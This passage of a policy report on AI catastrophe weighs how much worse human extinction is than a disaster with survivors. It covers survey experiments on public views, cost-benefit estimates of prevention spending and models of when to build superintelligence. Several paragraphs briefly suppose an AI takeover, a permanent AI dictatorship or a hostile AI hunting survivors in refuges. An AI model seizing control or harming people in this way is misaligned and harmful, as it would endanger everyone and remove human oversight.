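| Wide view, with each disaster compared with peace | 9.159 | 8.2 | The war |

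Even on the wide view, extinction is slightly worse if the only choice is between the two disasters. In that comparison, the people born during the recovery are extra people with mostly good lives, and their existence doesn't count against the war. But safety programmes try to prevent disasters, so the comparison with peace is more relevant. Someone who held the wide view would rather fund a programme to prevent the war than an equally effective one to prevent extinction.

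The view that only people now alive count avoids this result unless the survivors would be better off dead. The total view avoids it if the future would be good overall. The narrow view also avoids it if later lives are worth living, but only because it gives no weight to the hardship of anyone born after the disaster.

These totals also assume that death harms the person who dies. The ancient philosopher Epicurus denied this. If he was right, an AI that killed everyone instantly and painlessly would harm nobody, and almost any disaster that left survivors suffering would be worse.

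The same reasoning applies to AI takeovers that leave people alive. Thomas expects a great many views to support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives, and a permanent dictatorship could produce such lives indefinitely. Someone who gave extinction no extra weight could therefore fear a cruel takeover more than extinction, and would take no comfort from MacAskill's estimate that humanity would probably survive a takeover.

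## Survey experiments on how people judge extinction

Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him about extinction. In 2019, Schubert and colleagues became the first to test this, putting his comparison to 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and the students of Oxford University. They also tried to find out why people answer as they do. The reasons matter to anyone writing a safety standard, because a considered moral view deserves more deference than a first reaction to a strange question.

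### Testing Parfit's prediction

In a preliminary study, 78% of 183 Americans said that human extinction would be bad. When participants rated how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it, the average was 6.0 on a seven-point scale. They also rated funding for that work as somewhat more important than funding for areas such as education and health care. These answers support giving catastrophes priority, but they don't show whether people think extinction is much worse than a disaster with survivors.

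The researchers described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They lowered Parfit's 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference in badness was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dying or that between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted participants who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

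Each member of the public saw one of five versions, chosen at random:

- **Plain:** the question as above.
- **Zebras:** the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- **Sterilisation:** the catastrophe kills nobody but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- **Reminder:** the plain question, plus a note asking people to consider the long-term consequences. It explains that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and go on to a long future, but that extinction leaves no future.
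- **Very good future:** if humanity survives, even after an 80% catastrophe, it eventually enjoys a very long future without war, crime or depression.

The Oxford students saw only the plain and very-good-future versions. So did another 71 people, recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

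| Version | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People committed to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit expected, most people who saw the basic version of the question disagreed with him. Every other version raised the share who agreed, although the American increase for sterilisation could be due to chance.

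The answers give only limited information about W, the number of deaths someone treats as equal to extinction. The 80% catastrophe kills 6.56 billion people. If it is exactly as bad as its death toll, the second gap is larger only when W is above 13.1 billion, or 1.6 times the toll of extinction. Someone could therefore give extinction 1.5 times the weight of its deaths and still answer with the majority. Someone in the minority might set W at 15 billion, which is too low to choose Programme B over Programme A, or at a million times the toll of extinction. Most of the philosophers' disagreement is about values of W far above 13.1 billion.

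The percentages also leave out anyone who ranked the three outcomes in a different order, which was 17% of the British control group and 34% of the Oxford one. Some may have misread the question, and others may have thought that a world of bereaved survivors would be worse than an empty one, as some moral views imply. If we count these people, the British figures fall to 19% for the plain question, 39% for the reminder and 67% for the very good future. The share who agree with Parfit still rises across the three versions, but it no longer reaches half with the reminder.

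### Why the prompts change people's answers

The researchers think people neglect the future until something draws their attention to it. On this reading, people feel so strongly for the victims that they compare death tolls, and killing 80% of people is most of the way to killing everyone. The reminder contains no information about whether the future would be good or how much it matters. If it changes someone's answer, that person probably already cared about the future but hadn't applied that concern to the question.

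Other results fit this reading. The zebra and sterilisation versions don't mention the long term, yet they raised the share in Britain by more than 20 percentage points, perhaps because participants were less preoccupied with human deaths. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

Alternatively, participants may have taken the values they expressed from the prompts. The reminder asks them to "remember to consider" the long-term consequences, with those last words in bold, which strongly hints at what the researchers think is relevant. No participants received a similarly emphasized reminder of the 6.56 billion deaths, or an argument that people who never exist can't be harmed. Some participants may have given the answer that seemed to fit the instructions.

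The results from the versions without a hint have other explanations too. Many people care about zebras more as a species than as individuals, so their answers about zebras may not reveal a hidden concern for humanity's future. If everyone became sterile, people alive today would grow old with no younger generation to care for them or continue their projects. Someone with a person-affecting view could find that much worse than 80% sterility.

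The prompts may also affect answers by changing people's beliefs about the facts. Participants who get the plain question aren't told that humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe. Anyone who assumes it would end civilisation for good has reason to see the first gap as larger, however much they care about the future. Participants who get the reminder are told that recovery is possible, and those who get the very-good-future version are told that it will happen. Asking participants how likely they thought recovery was would help to separate this explanation from the other two.

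The very-good-future version makes the future long, certain and wonderful all at once, and also adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The Americans in the preliminary study expected that if humanity survived, its future would be only about as good as the present. So the 77% figure shows how people judge the loss of a future that most of them probably don't expect, though it suggests they think the quality of the future matters.

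The answers of people committed to reducing existential risk don't settle the matter either. The researchers seem right to take the 86% as evidence that the question measures something connected to behaviour, but many of these people had probably read some version of Parfit's argument long before the survey. They may have reflected more carefully than the public, or absorbed the values of the groups they joined.

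Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the wording almost certainly caused the shifts. This is equally strong evidence against the claim that most people firmly believe only the deaths count and the claim that most people firmly share Parfit's view. The design can't show what people would answer after hearing the best arguments on both sides, or whether a reminder's effect lasts even a week. Schubert concludes that lay views "may be relatively unstable", partly because most people have not thought much about the subject.

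### Later studies and samples from other countries

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the Parfit question since 2019. The closest follow-up is by Coleman and colleagues, who ran five studies in the United States and China. They asked whether extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. In their two American surveys, of 185 and 251 people, 69% and 66% said it would be bad, about 7% said good, and the rest said neither.

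They also found that people's priorities are hard to change. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability at which they thought preventing extinction should become society's top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But it did not detectably change how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as health care. In another experiment, with 568 people, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value had no effect on priorities either. In the 2019 study, showing participants a few sentences doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so it may be much easier to change how bad people say extinction is than to change what they want a government to do about it.

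The format of a question can affect people's answers as much as its content. In one of these surveys, 63% of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". A different sample ranked it sixth out of eight issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. But people may not be setting priorities by expected deaths at all. The median participant in the first sample put the chance of extinction at 5%, which means 410 million expected deaths. The low ranking therefore doesn't show that people reject giving extinction extra weight beyond the deaths it would cause.

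Other researchers have studied the values that might lie behind W. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports that participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This is some evidence against the idea that the 2019 prompts created concern for future lives from nothing. But when the preliminary study asked 183 Americans whether a happy person's coming into existence makes the world better, their answers averaged 4.5 out of 7, close to the midpoint.

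A pilot by the think tank Rethink Priorities suggests that many people have no settled view. The think tank's *Longtermism summary* reports that respondents on average supported an argument for putting people alive today first. Their answers to an argument for putting the distant future first centred on the midpoint, and the researchers suspect that people were unsure what to make of it. The researchers had also tried to measure person-affecting views directly, but with little success because people found the questions very hard to understand.

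Estimates of how many people share longtermist values depend on the measure. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) estimated that roughly 25% of Americans have very high concern for both near and distant generations. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) found a share of about 20% across eight studies with 6,866 participants. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) give a range of 3% to 20% in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*.

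These numbers are probably a poor guide to how many people would set W very high. In one of the eight studies, with 903 participants, people expressed about as much concern for those living in 10,000 years as for those living in 100, but most answers were near the top of the scale. People can agree that future people matter without giving anything up. They can also care a great deal about how well future people live without caring whether any exist, which is roughly the wide person-affecting view.

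Law and colleagues tested whether they could increase moral concern for future people, in three studies with 8,775 participants. Some people imagined leading a committee that protected future generations, and others worked through a thought experiment, adapted from MacAskill, about preventing harm at different times. Both exercises raised concern. In the first study, however, the control group saw no material, so participants may have worked out what the researchers hoped to hear, as with the 2019 reminder.

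There is little evidence from outside Britain and the United States, and none on how people there compare extinction with near-extinction. Coleman and colleagues surveyed 143 people in China, of whom 70% said extinction would be bad and 9% said it would be good. The median Chinese participant put the chance of extinction this century at 15% and thought it would have to reach 40% for extinction to become the top priority. The US medians were 5% and 30%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

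Larger international studies ask about future generations instead of extinction:

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Law and colleagues | Five-country replication | The thought experiment raised concern for future people |
| *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* | 2,938 people in ten countries, including Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea | Wide support for more legal protection of future people |
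| Fairbrother and colleagues | Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China | Most people say they care about future generations |

According to the Akron Legal News, the exercises by Law and colleagues worked in countries including Argentina, South Africa and the Philippines. *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) reports support for putting future people's interests above those of present people in some lawmaking scenarios. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020), in *How much do we value future generations*, also asked about policies that would require sacrifices today. None of these results shows how people in Seoul or Manila would answer Parfit's question.

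### Attitudes to extinction from AI

Most people who reject the 2023 statement on extinction from AI seem to do so for reasons other than thinking extinction would be acceptable. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* recounts an earlier survey in which 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other problems were more important, often naming climate change.

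Rethink Priorities found that younger opponents cited other priorities more often than older ones, by 43% to 28%. A further 23% of opponents didn't believe that AI would cause extinction, and 7.9% thought it was not yet a threat. If these shares hold for opponents in general, about 9% of all Americans rejected the statement because of other priorities and 6% because they doubted that AI would cause extinction. Either group could still think that extinction would be far worse than a disaster with survivors, and the 59% who agreed could have done so without giving extinction any extra weight. The original poll dates from June 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

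A stronger form of the complaint about other priorities, known as the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then measured participants' concerns.

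The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that American and British participants were much more worried about present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe increased their fear of it, but they remained more concerned about present harms. Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

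This is good evidence against the distraction hypothesis as it applies to readers' worries, but weaker evidence about regulators and companies. A reader can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another, while a testing team has a fixed number of hours. Law and colleagues found this difference. When participants had a limited amount of moral concern to distribute, they took the extra concern for future people from the share for their own groups. A standard that required more testing for extinction risks could therefore reduce testing for other harms, even if its readers cared no less about those harms.

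Supporters of AI regulation have a tactical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. If they are right, a campaign could win support for a safety standard without mentioning extinction, but that support would not show that the public wants extinction to be given extra weight.

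### What surveys can contribute to a standard

A safety standard affects many people who had no part in writing it, so it matters whether they would accept the ranking behind it. About four in five members of the public, when first asked, don't share the judgement of a regulator who treats extinction as a million times worse than its death toll alone would imply. Such a regulator would have reason to defend the judgement openly and to expect resistance if acting on it proves burdensome. The public's disagreement isn't evidence that the judgement is wrong, just as the 77% who agree with Parfit after reading about a wonderful future don't show that he was right.

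Regulators shouldn't rely on their own sense of public opinion either. Two surveys with 1,000 participants in total, described in The Conversation (2026), found that Americans cared substantially about future generations but underestimated how much other Americans cared. A drafter who makes the same mistake might leave out protections the public would support.

Because people's answers are unstable, a regulator could justify almost any policy by choosing the wording of the survey. One safeguard would be to ask the question in several ways, give participants arguments on both sides, and publish all the results. Participants could also choose between programmes like A and B, with stated death tolls, probabilities and chances of recovery, since those are closer to the choices that people writing a standard have to make. Better data may come from ORI's *The End of the World*, a project that the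 US National Science Foundation is funding until 2028. The project's plans include nationally representative surveys on extinction and on the disasters that might cause it.

Even a perfect survey of Americans would leave out most of the people an AI catastrophe could kill, and no survey can include people who aren't yet born. The surveys so far also focus on how bad extinction would be and how much priority to give it. They don't cover what chance of extinction a company may impose on everyone else in return for the benefits of its product, a question that anyone writing a rule about releasing AI systems has to answer.

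## Cost-benefit calculations that count only present lives

When governments decide whether a crash barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost, they usually rely on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Several economists and philosophers have applied this method to catastrophes and concluded that the potential deaths of people now alive are enough to justify far more spending on prevention, whatever value we place on future generations.

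### Putting a price on risk

The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is the monetary value agencies place on preventing one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $7 million. Economists estimate these amounts by asking people directly, or by looking at how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs and how much people spend on safety products such as bike helmets.

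The U.S. Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a life in 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Academic estimates vary much more. UVA Darden, a business school, gives a range of $45,000 to $18.3 million, and reports that in one study of asteroid detection, the value of a life affected the result more than any other input.

Richard Posner, a federal judge and law professor, applied this kind of analysis to catastrophes in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006), he argues that governments should compare the yearly cost of protection with the average yearly death toll, which is 2,500 for a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century. According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of the book, Posner examined asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism.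 He set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance.

Parson agreed that all four risks deserved more effort, but found the cost-benefit framework thin and unevenly applied. Posner's reported figures fit that criticism. In a talk covered by Reason, he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, using $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. A critic in Mises Daily reports that he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. By those figures, killing 100 million Americans is worse than killing everyone. Posner may have had a reason for using a lower value per life for extinction, but nobody can use these figures to rank the two disasters.

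### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

The most careful version of the argument is in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. Thornley has argued against person-affecting views elsewhere, but he and Shulman try to show that people who hold them should still want much more spending to prevent catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

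One such calculation starts with Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% risk of at least one catastrophe in those 100 years, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

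Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures for the U.S. government. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. Their cost estimates total $319.6 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume the package would cut the risk of catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%.

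A cut of that size lowers each American's risk of death by five-ninths of that amount, or about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, it saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

Agencies also discount future benefits, so Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit shrinks to $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

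Some of that $646 billion benefit goes to children born during the decade. Americans alive in 2025 would get about 80% of the life-years saved, worth $517 billion. So even someone who cares only about Americans now alive has reason to support the package.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, and they also run the numbers with a higher VSL and a lower discount rate:

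| | Cautious case | Less cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 | About 917,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% a year | 3% a year |
| Benefit after discounting | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Cost | $400 billion | $400 billion |
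| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | 20 |

Neither case includes the lives of foreigners or the benefit of preventing smaller disasters.

### How well the inputs hold up

The 17% figure matters less than it seems to because it doesn't appear in the final multiplication. The benefit depends only on the size of the cut in risk, though a lower starting risk makes the same cut harder to achieve.

There is some reason to start lower, because Ord's 10% is the risk of an *existential* catastrophe from AI, which includes takeovers that leave most people alive. If only a fifth of these AI catastrophes would kill most people, in line with MacAskill's guess about takeovers, AI would contribute 2% instead of 10%, and the total risk would fall to about 1% per decade. On the other hand, Ord's 3% for engineered pandemics leaves out those that would kill billions of people without destroying humanity's potential.

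The assumed effect of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest input. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar. But this only restates the assumption, and the bar is higher than it sounds because only about 18 of every 1,000 worlds have a catastrophe to prevent. The package would have to prevent one in 18 of those catastrophes, or more than a quarter in the less cautious case. One in 18 seems plausible for a $400 billion programme, but nobody has measured either figure.

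Toby Ord raised a related problem in a published reply to an earlier version of the chapter. Cost-benefit analysis is supposed to test each extra dollar, but a package of measures can pass on average even if much of the spending fails that test. If the best half of the spending produced 80% of the cautious benefit, the other half would cost $200 billion and produce $129 billion in benefits. Shulman and Thornley agreed that the problem was important, but thought each measure would plausibly pass under more realistic assumptions. After the exchange, they added a less cautious estimate to the chapter.

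Ord also pointed out that the case for the package is much weaker outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people and, by his estimate, uses a VSL about a fifth as high, so the same package would be worth about one twenty-fifth as much to Britain. If Britain paid the whole cost, even the less cautious ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8. Shulman and Thornley answer that countries could share the cost. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, which is true, though they need fewer partners if the package already passes the cost-benefit test for the United States alone.

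The cost-benefit case is stronger for AI than for the package as a whole. AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk, but Shulman and Thornley allot at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. U.S. agencies have to show that the benefits of major regulations exceed their costs, and a binding AI safety standard that cost companies $10 billion could pass that test on the same grounds.

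But the evidence about AI is also weaker. The pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if they prevented only disasters like COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the annual risk of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to support a similar estimate.

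#### Whether VSL still works when everyone is at risk

Some critics doubt that anyone should use VSL for catastrophes. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, objects that agencies designed the number for much smaller trade-offs, and that the U.S. government would pay far more than the standard figure to save a few hostages. MacAskill had argued there that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. He didn't expect the government to spend that much, but took the number as a sign of how much latent demand for safety exists.

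The objection about scale has little force against Shulman and Thornley's package. The package would cut risk by 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or about 1 in 18,000 per year. That is close to the small changes in risk that economists use to estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL). Many people could afford the one-time cost of about $1,200 per American, and agencies already add up small benefits across the whole population when they regulate air pollution.

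A better objection is that people usually decide what to pay for their own safety while expecting their family, friends and country to outlive them. They could lose all of these at once in a catastrophe. The value of a statistical life (VSL) leaves out what they would pay to prevent that, so it probably undervalues the package.

According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, however, removing one possible disaster lowers the background risk people face and makes them somewhat less willing to pay to remove the next. A government therefore can't assess each programme in isolation.

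Health agencies often value years of life instead of whole lives, which brings the estimated benefit closer to the cost. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the cautious estimate of the benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite, it would be about $206 billion, and the package would fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the lower threshold has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the 1990s.

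*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* also counts only people now alive. It assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century and a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes a hundredth of that risk. The average cost is $9,200 per year of life saved. A government that pays $50,000 for a year of healthy life should consider this good value, but the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. Counting only present lives can therefore rank preventing catastrophes above many things governments buy, but not above all other spending.

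### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones begins by comparing AI risk with COVID-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

Jones uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person. This extrapolates VSL much further than Shulman and Thornley do, since 1% is a hundred times the usual risk of one in 10,000. Jones partly corrects for this by treating each further dollar of spending as a greater loss when people have less left to consume.

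In his baseline, there is a single 1% risk that AI kills everyone, and it arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
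|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| The VSL is $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he chose. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations. That happens when the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. For example, with a risk of 0.1% and the other baseline values, even the first dollar spent buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

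Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". His suggested minimum of 1% of GDP is over $310 billion a year, about 300 times what Shulman and Thornley's package allots to AI each year. Nobody knows how much risk a dollar of AI safety spending removes, so the 15.8% and 8.1% figures are best read as illustrations. The case for spending more than the world does now is much stronger, because it holds under most of the changes Jones tries.

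In the baseline, the best policy still leaves a 0.67% chance that everyone dies, which is about 55 million expected deaths worldwide. The calculation doesn't show that this remaining risk is acceptable. Jones assumes here that companies will build advanced AI, whereas he used his 2024 growth model to examine what risk would be worth taking for AI's benefits.

### Extinction counts for nine-fifths as much

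None of these calculations gives extinction extra weight beyond the deaths it causes. In a world of 9 billion people, Shulman and Thornley's method treats extinction as 1.8 times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 5 billion, because 1.8 times as many people die. The result is the same whether or not the 4 billion survivors rebuild civilisation.

Of the two safety programmes described at the start of this report, Programme A, against the disaster that kills 90% of people, would save 297,000 American lives on average. Programme B, against extinction, would save 66,000. At $7 million per life and before discounting, a U.S. agency should be willing to pay up to $2.08 trillion for A and up to $462 billion for B. If each programme cost $400 billion, both would pass a cost-benefit test, but A would have a far larger benefit.

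The difference matters for nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. He puts the risk from AI at 10%, so someone counting deaths could treat the nuclear risk as half as large as the AI risk, while someone concerned only with existential catastrophe would treat it as a hundredth as large. Shulman and Thornley accept this, and say that a longtermist government with the same budget would probably move money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics.

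So their argument gives good support for prioritising catastrophes, but not for giving extinction more priority than its death toll would justify. A regulator could use it to justify requiring expensive tests for loss of control, but not to justify favouring those tests over equally expensive ones that would prevent more deaths from a recoverable pandemic.

### Whether longtermist policy overshoots

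Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should accept this method in politics anyway. They object that the argument from future lives "overshoots" because it supports more spending to prevent catastrophes but would also require extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in existential risk.

According to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), if every present and future life were worth just $50,000, extinction would cost $150 quintillion. It would then make economic sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the size of the world economy, on preventing a cataclysmic asteroid strike.

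Shulman and Thornley suggest that a government that took such numbers seriously might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on things like Social Security and medical care. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it.

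They also think it would achieve little more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The best measures against existential risk already pass the ordinary test, and each further measure has less risk left to remove. They illustrate this with an engineered pathogen that has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research that halved the chance of infection on that scale would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but only 0.25 if a monitoring network had already halved the chance that such an outbreak would become an existential catastrophe.

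Jones's results fit this claim. Counting future people as well as present ones nearly doubles the best level of spending, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, but lowers the remaining risk only from 0.67% to 0.56%. The reduction is small partly because he assumes that half of the risk cannot be removed and that spending on the rest has diminishing returns. Counting future people would matter much more if some expensive measure could remove a large risk that cheaper ones couldn't reduce.

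The worry about overshooting also explains why Shulman and Thornley criticize Jason Matheny, an economist who in 2007 estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction by asteroid. They object to longtermists who count future lives when calculating a measure's cost-effectiveness, but compare the result with the thresholds that agencies use for present lives. Almost anything that slightly reduces extinction risk would pass this test, and governments that funded it all would spend far more than most citizens would accept. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie also get their low cost per year of life by counting future generations.

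This is a fair criticism of mixing the two methods, but Matheny also made a calculation that doesn't mix them. RealClearScience quotes him as concluding that ordinary VSL figures would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity expected to die out within a generation.

#### Ord's reply

Ord denies that longtermism has to lead to excessive spending. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may force its citizens to give up. People who believe that all nationalities matter equally don't usually conclude that their government should impoverish them to help foreigners. Ord also thinks that duties to past generations can make extinction especially bad, but he sees no reason why those duties should lead to unlimited spending. He proposed multiplying spending on existential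 risk by at least 100, with perhaps 1% of world output as a longer-term target.

He also objected to the phrase "democratically unacceptable". Voters elect representatives partly to exercise moral leadership, as politicians did in ending slavery, so asking a government to care about future people does not seem undemocratic. A policy that voters would never tolerate is better described as infeasible. A commenter in *There are clear moral objections against pursuing democratically unacceptable policies* similarly argued that the objection to a policy that could not last is more practical than moral.

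Shulman and Thornley answered that they were criticising the best-known longtermist argument, which starts from the enormous number of future lives. They agreed that other longtermist arguments don't justify excessive costs, but thought a government couldn't use them to work out how much risk a measure must remove per $1 billion to be worth funding. They didn't object to citizens campaigning for future generations, only to governments imposing heavy costs far beyond what citizens are willing to pay.

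Ord seems right that there are many options between ignoring future people and letting their interests decide everything. Whether a policy goes too far depends on the size of W. With Bostrom's conservative figure, which makes extinction 1.2 million times as bad as its death toll, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would be worth about $1.4 quintillion to the United States on the cautious assumptions, or 45,000 years of its GDP. At 4.5 times the death toll, enough for Programme B to match Programme A, the same cut would be worth $5.3 trillion. Spread over a decade, that is under 2% of GDP a year, which a democracy could decide to pay.

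But Shulman and Thornley's question about the threshold is still a good one. Ord's target of 1% of world output sets a budget, not how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors. An agency with a VSL has an imperfect but public method for setting it, whereas one that wanted to use a W of 4.5 times the death toll would have to explain why it hadn't chosen 2 or 50.

### Refuges and what people will pay for them

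Ordinary cost-benefit analysis places very little value on what Shulman and Thornley call *pure longtermist goods*, which improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people alive today. Their main example is a refuge, a large, well-equipped shelter where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation.

Suppose a refuge held 10,000 Americans who would otherwise die in any global catastrophe. With a 1.85% risk of catastrophe over the decade, the refuge would save 185 lives on average, worth about $660 million on the cautious assumptions. An agency counting only present lives should pay no more than that, even if those 10,000 people would be the only humans left.

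Refuges are an unusually clear test of Parfit's ranking because they are meant almost entirely to ensure that some people survive a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone. They would probably help more against a pandemic or a nuclear winter than against a hostile AI that could search for the people inside.

Shulman and Thornley's remedy is to count people's *altruistic willingness to pay*, the amount they would give to uphold their moral commitments. The idea comes from legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that agencies should include these amounts in cost-benefit analysis. There is some precedent. When the U.S. Department of Justice assessed rules on disabled access, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Longtermists would then try to persuade their fellow citizens, and the government would build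 refuges to the extent that citizens were willing to pay.

If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. They are optimistic about persuading people, partly because the share of Britons who found extinction uniquely bad rose so much when Schubert and colleagues mentioned the future. That result is a weak basis for predicting what people would pay, because the participants didn't have to give anything up.

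A payment of $5 would also imply only a little extra weight for extinction. Suppose that refuges costing $16.5 billion over a decade lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and that this was the most Americans would pay for them. They would be valuing humanity's survival at $165 trillion, on top of the value of their own lives. At $7 million each, the lives of all 330 million Americans are worth $2,310 trillion. The extra weight would therefore be about 7% of the death toll, but Programme B would need an extra weight of 350% to match Programme A.

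## Models of when to build superintelligence for the benefit of people now alive

Making AI safer can delay it as well as cost money, though cost-benefit calculations usually count only the money. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could prevent most of those deaths, each day of delay would mean many deaths that it could have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long it is worth waiting if only the interests of people who already exist count.

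Bostrom's 2003 argument, which counted everyone who might ever live, could justify delays of millions of years. When he counts only people now alive, the best delay is often a few months or years, and sometimes there is no reason to wait.

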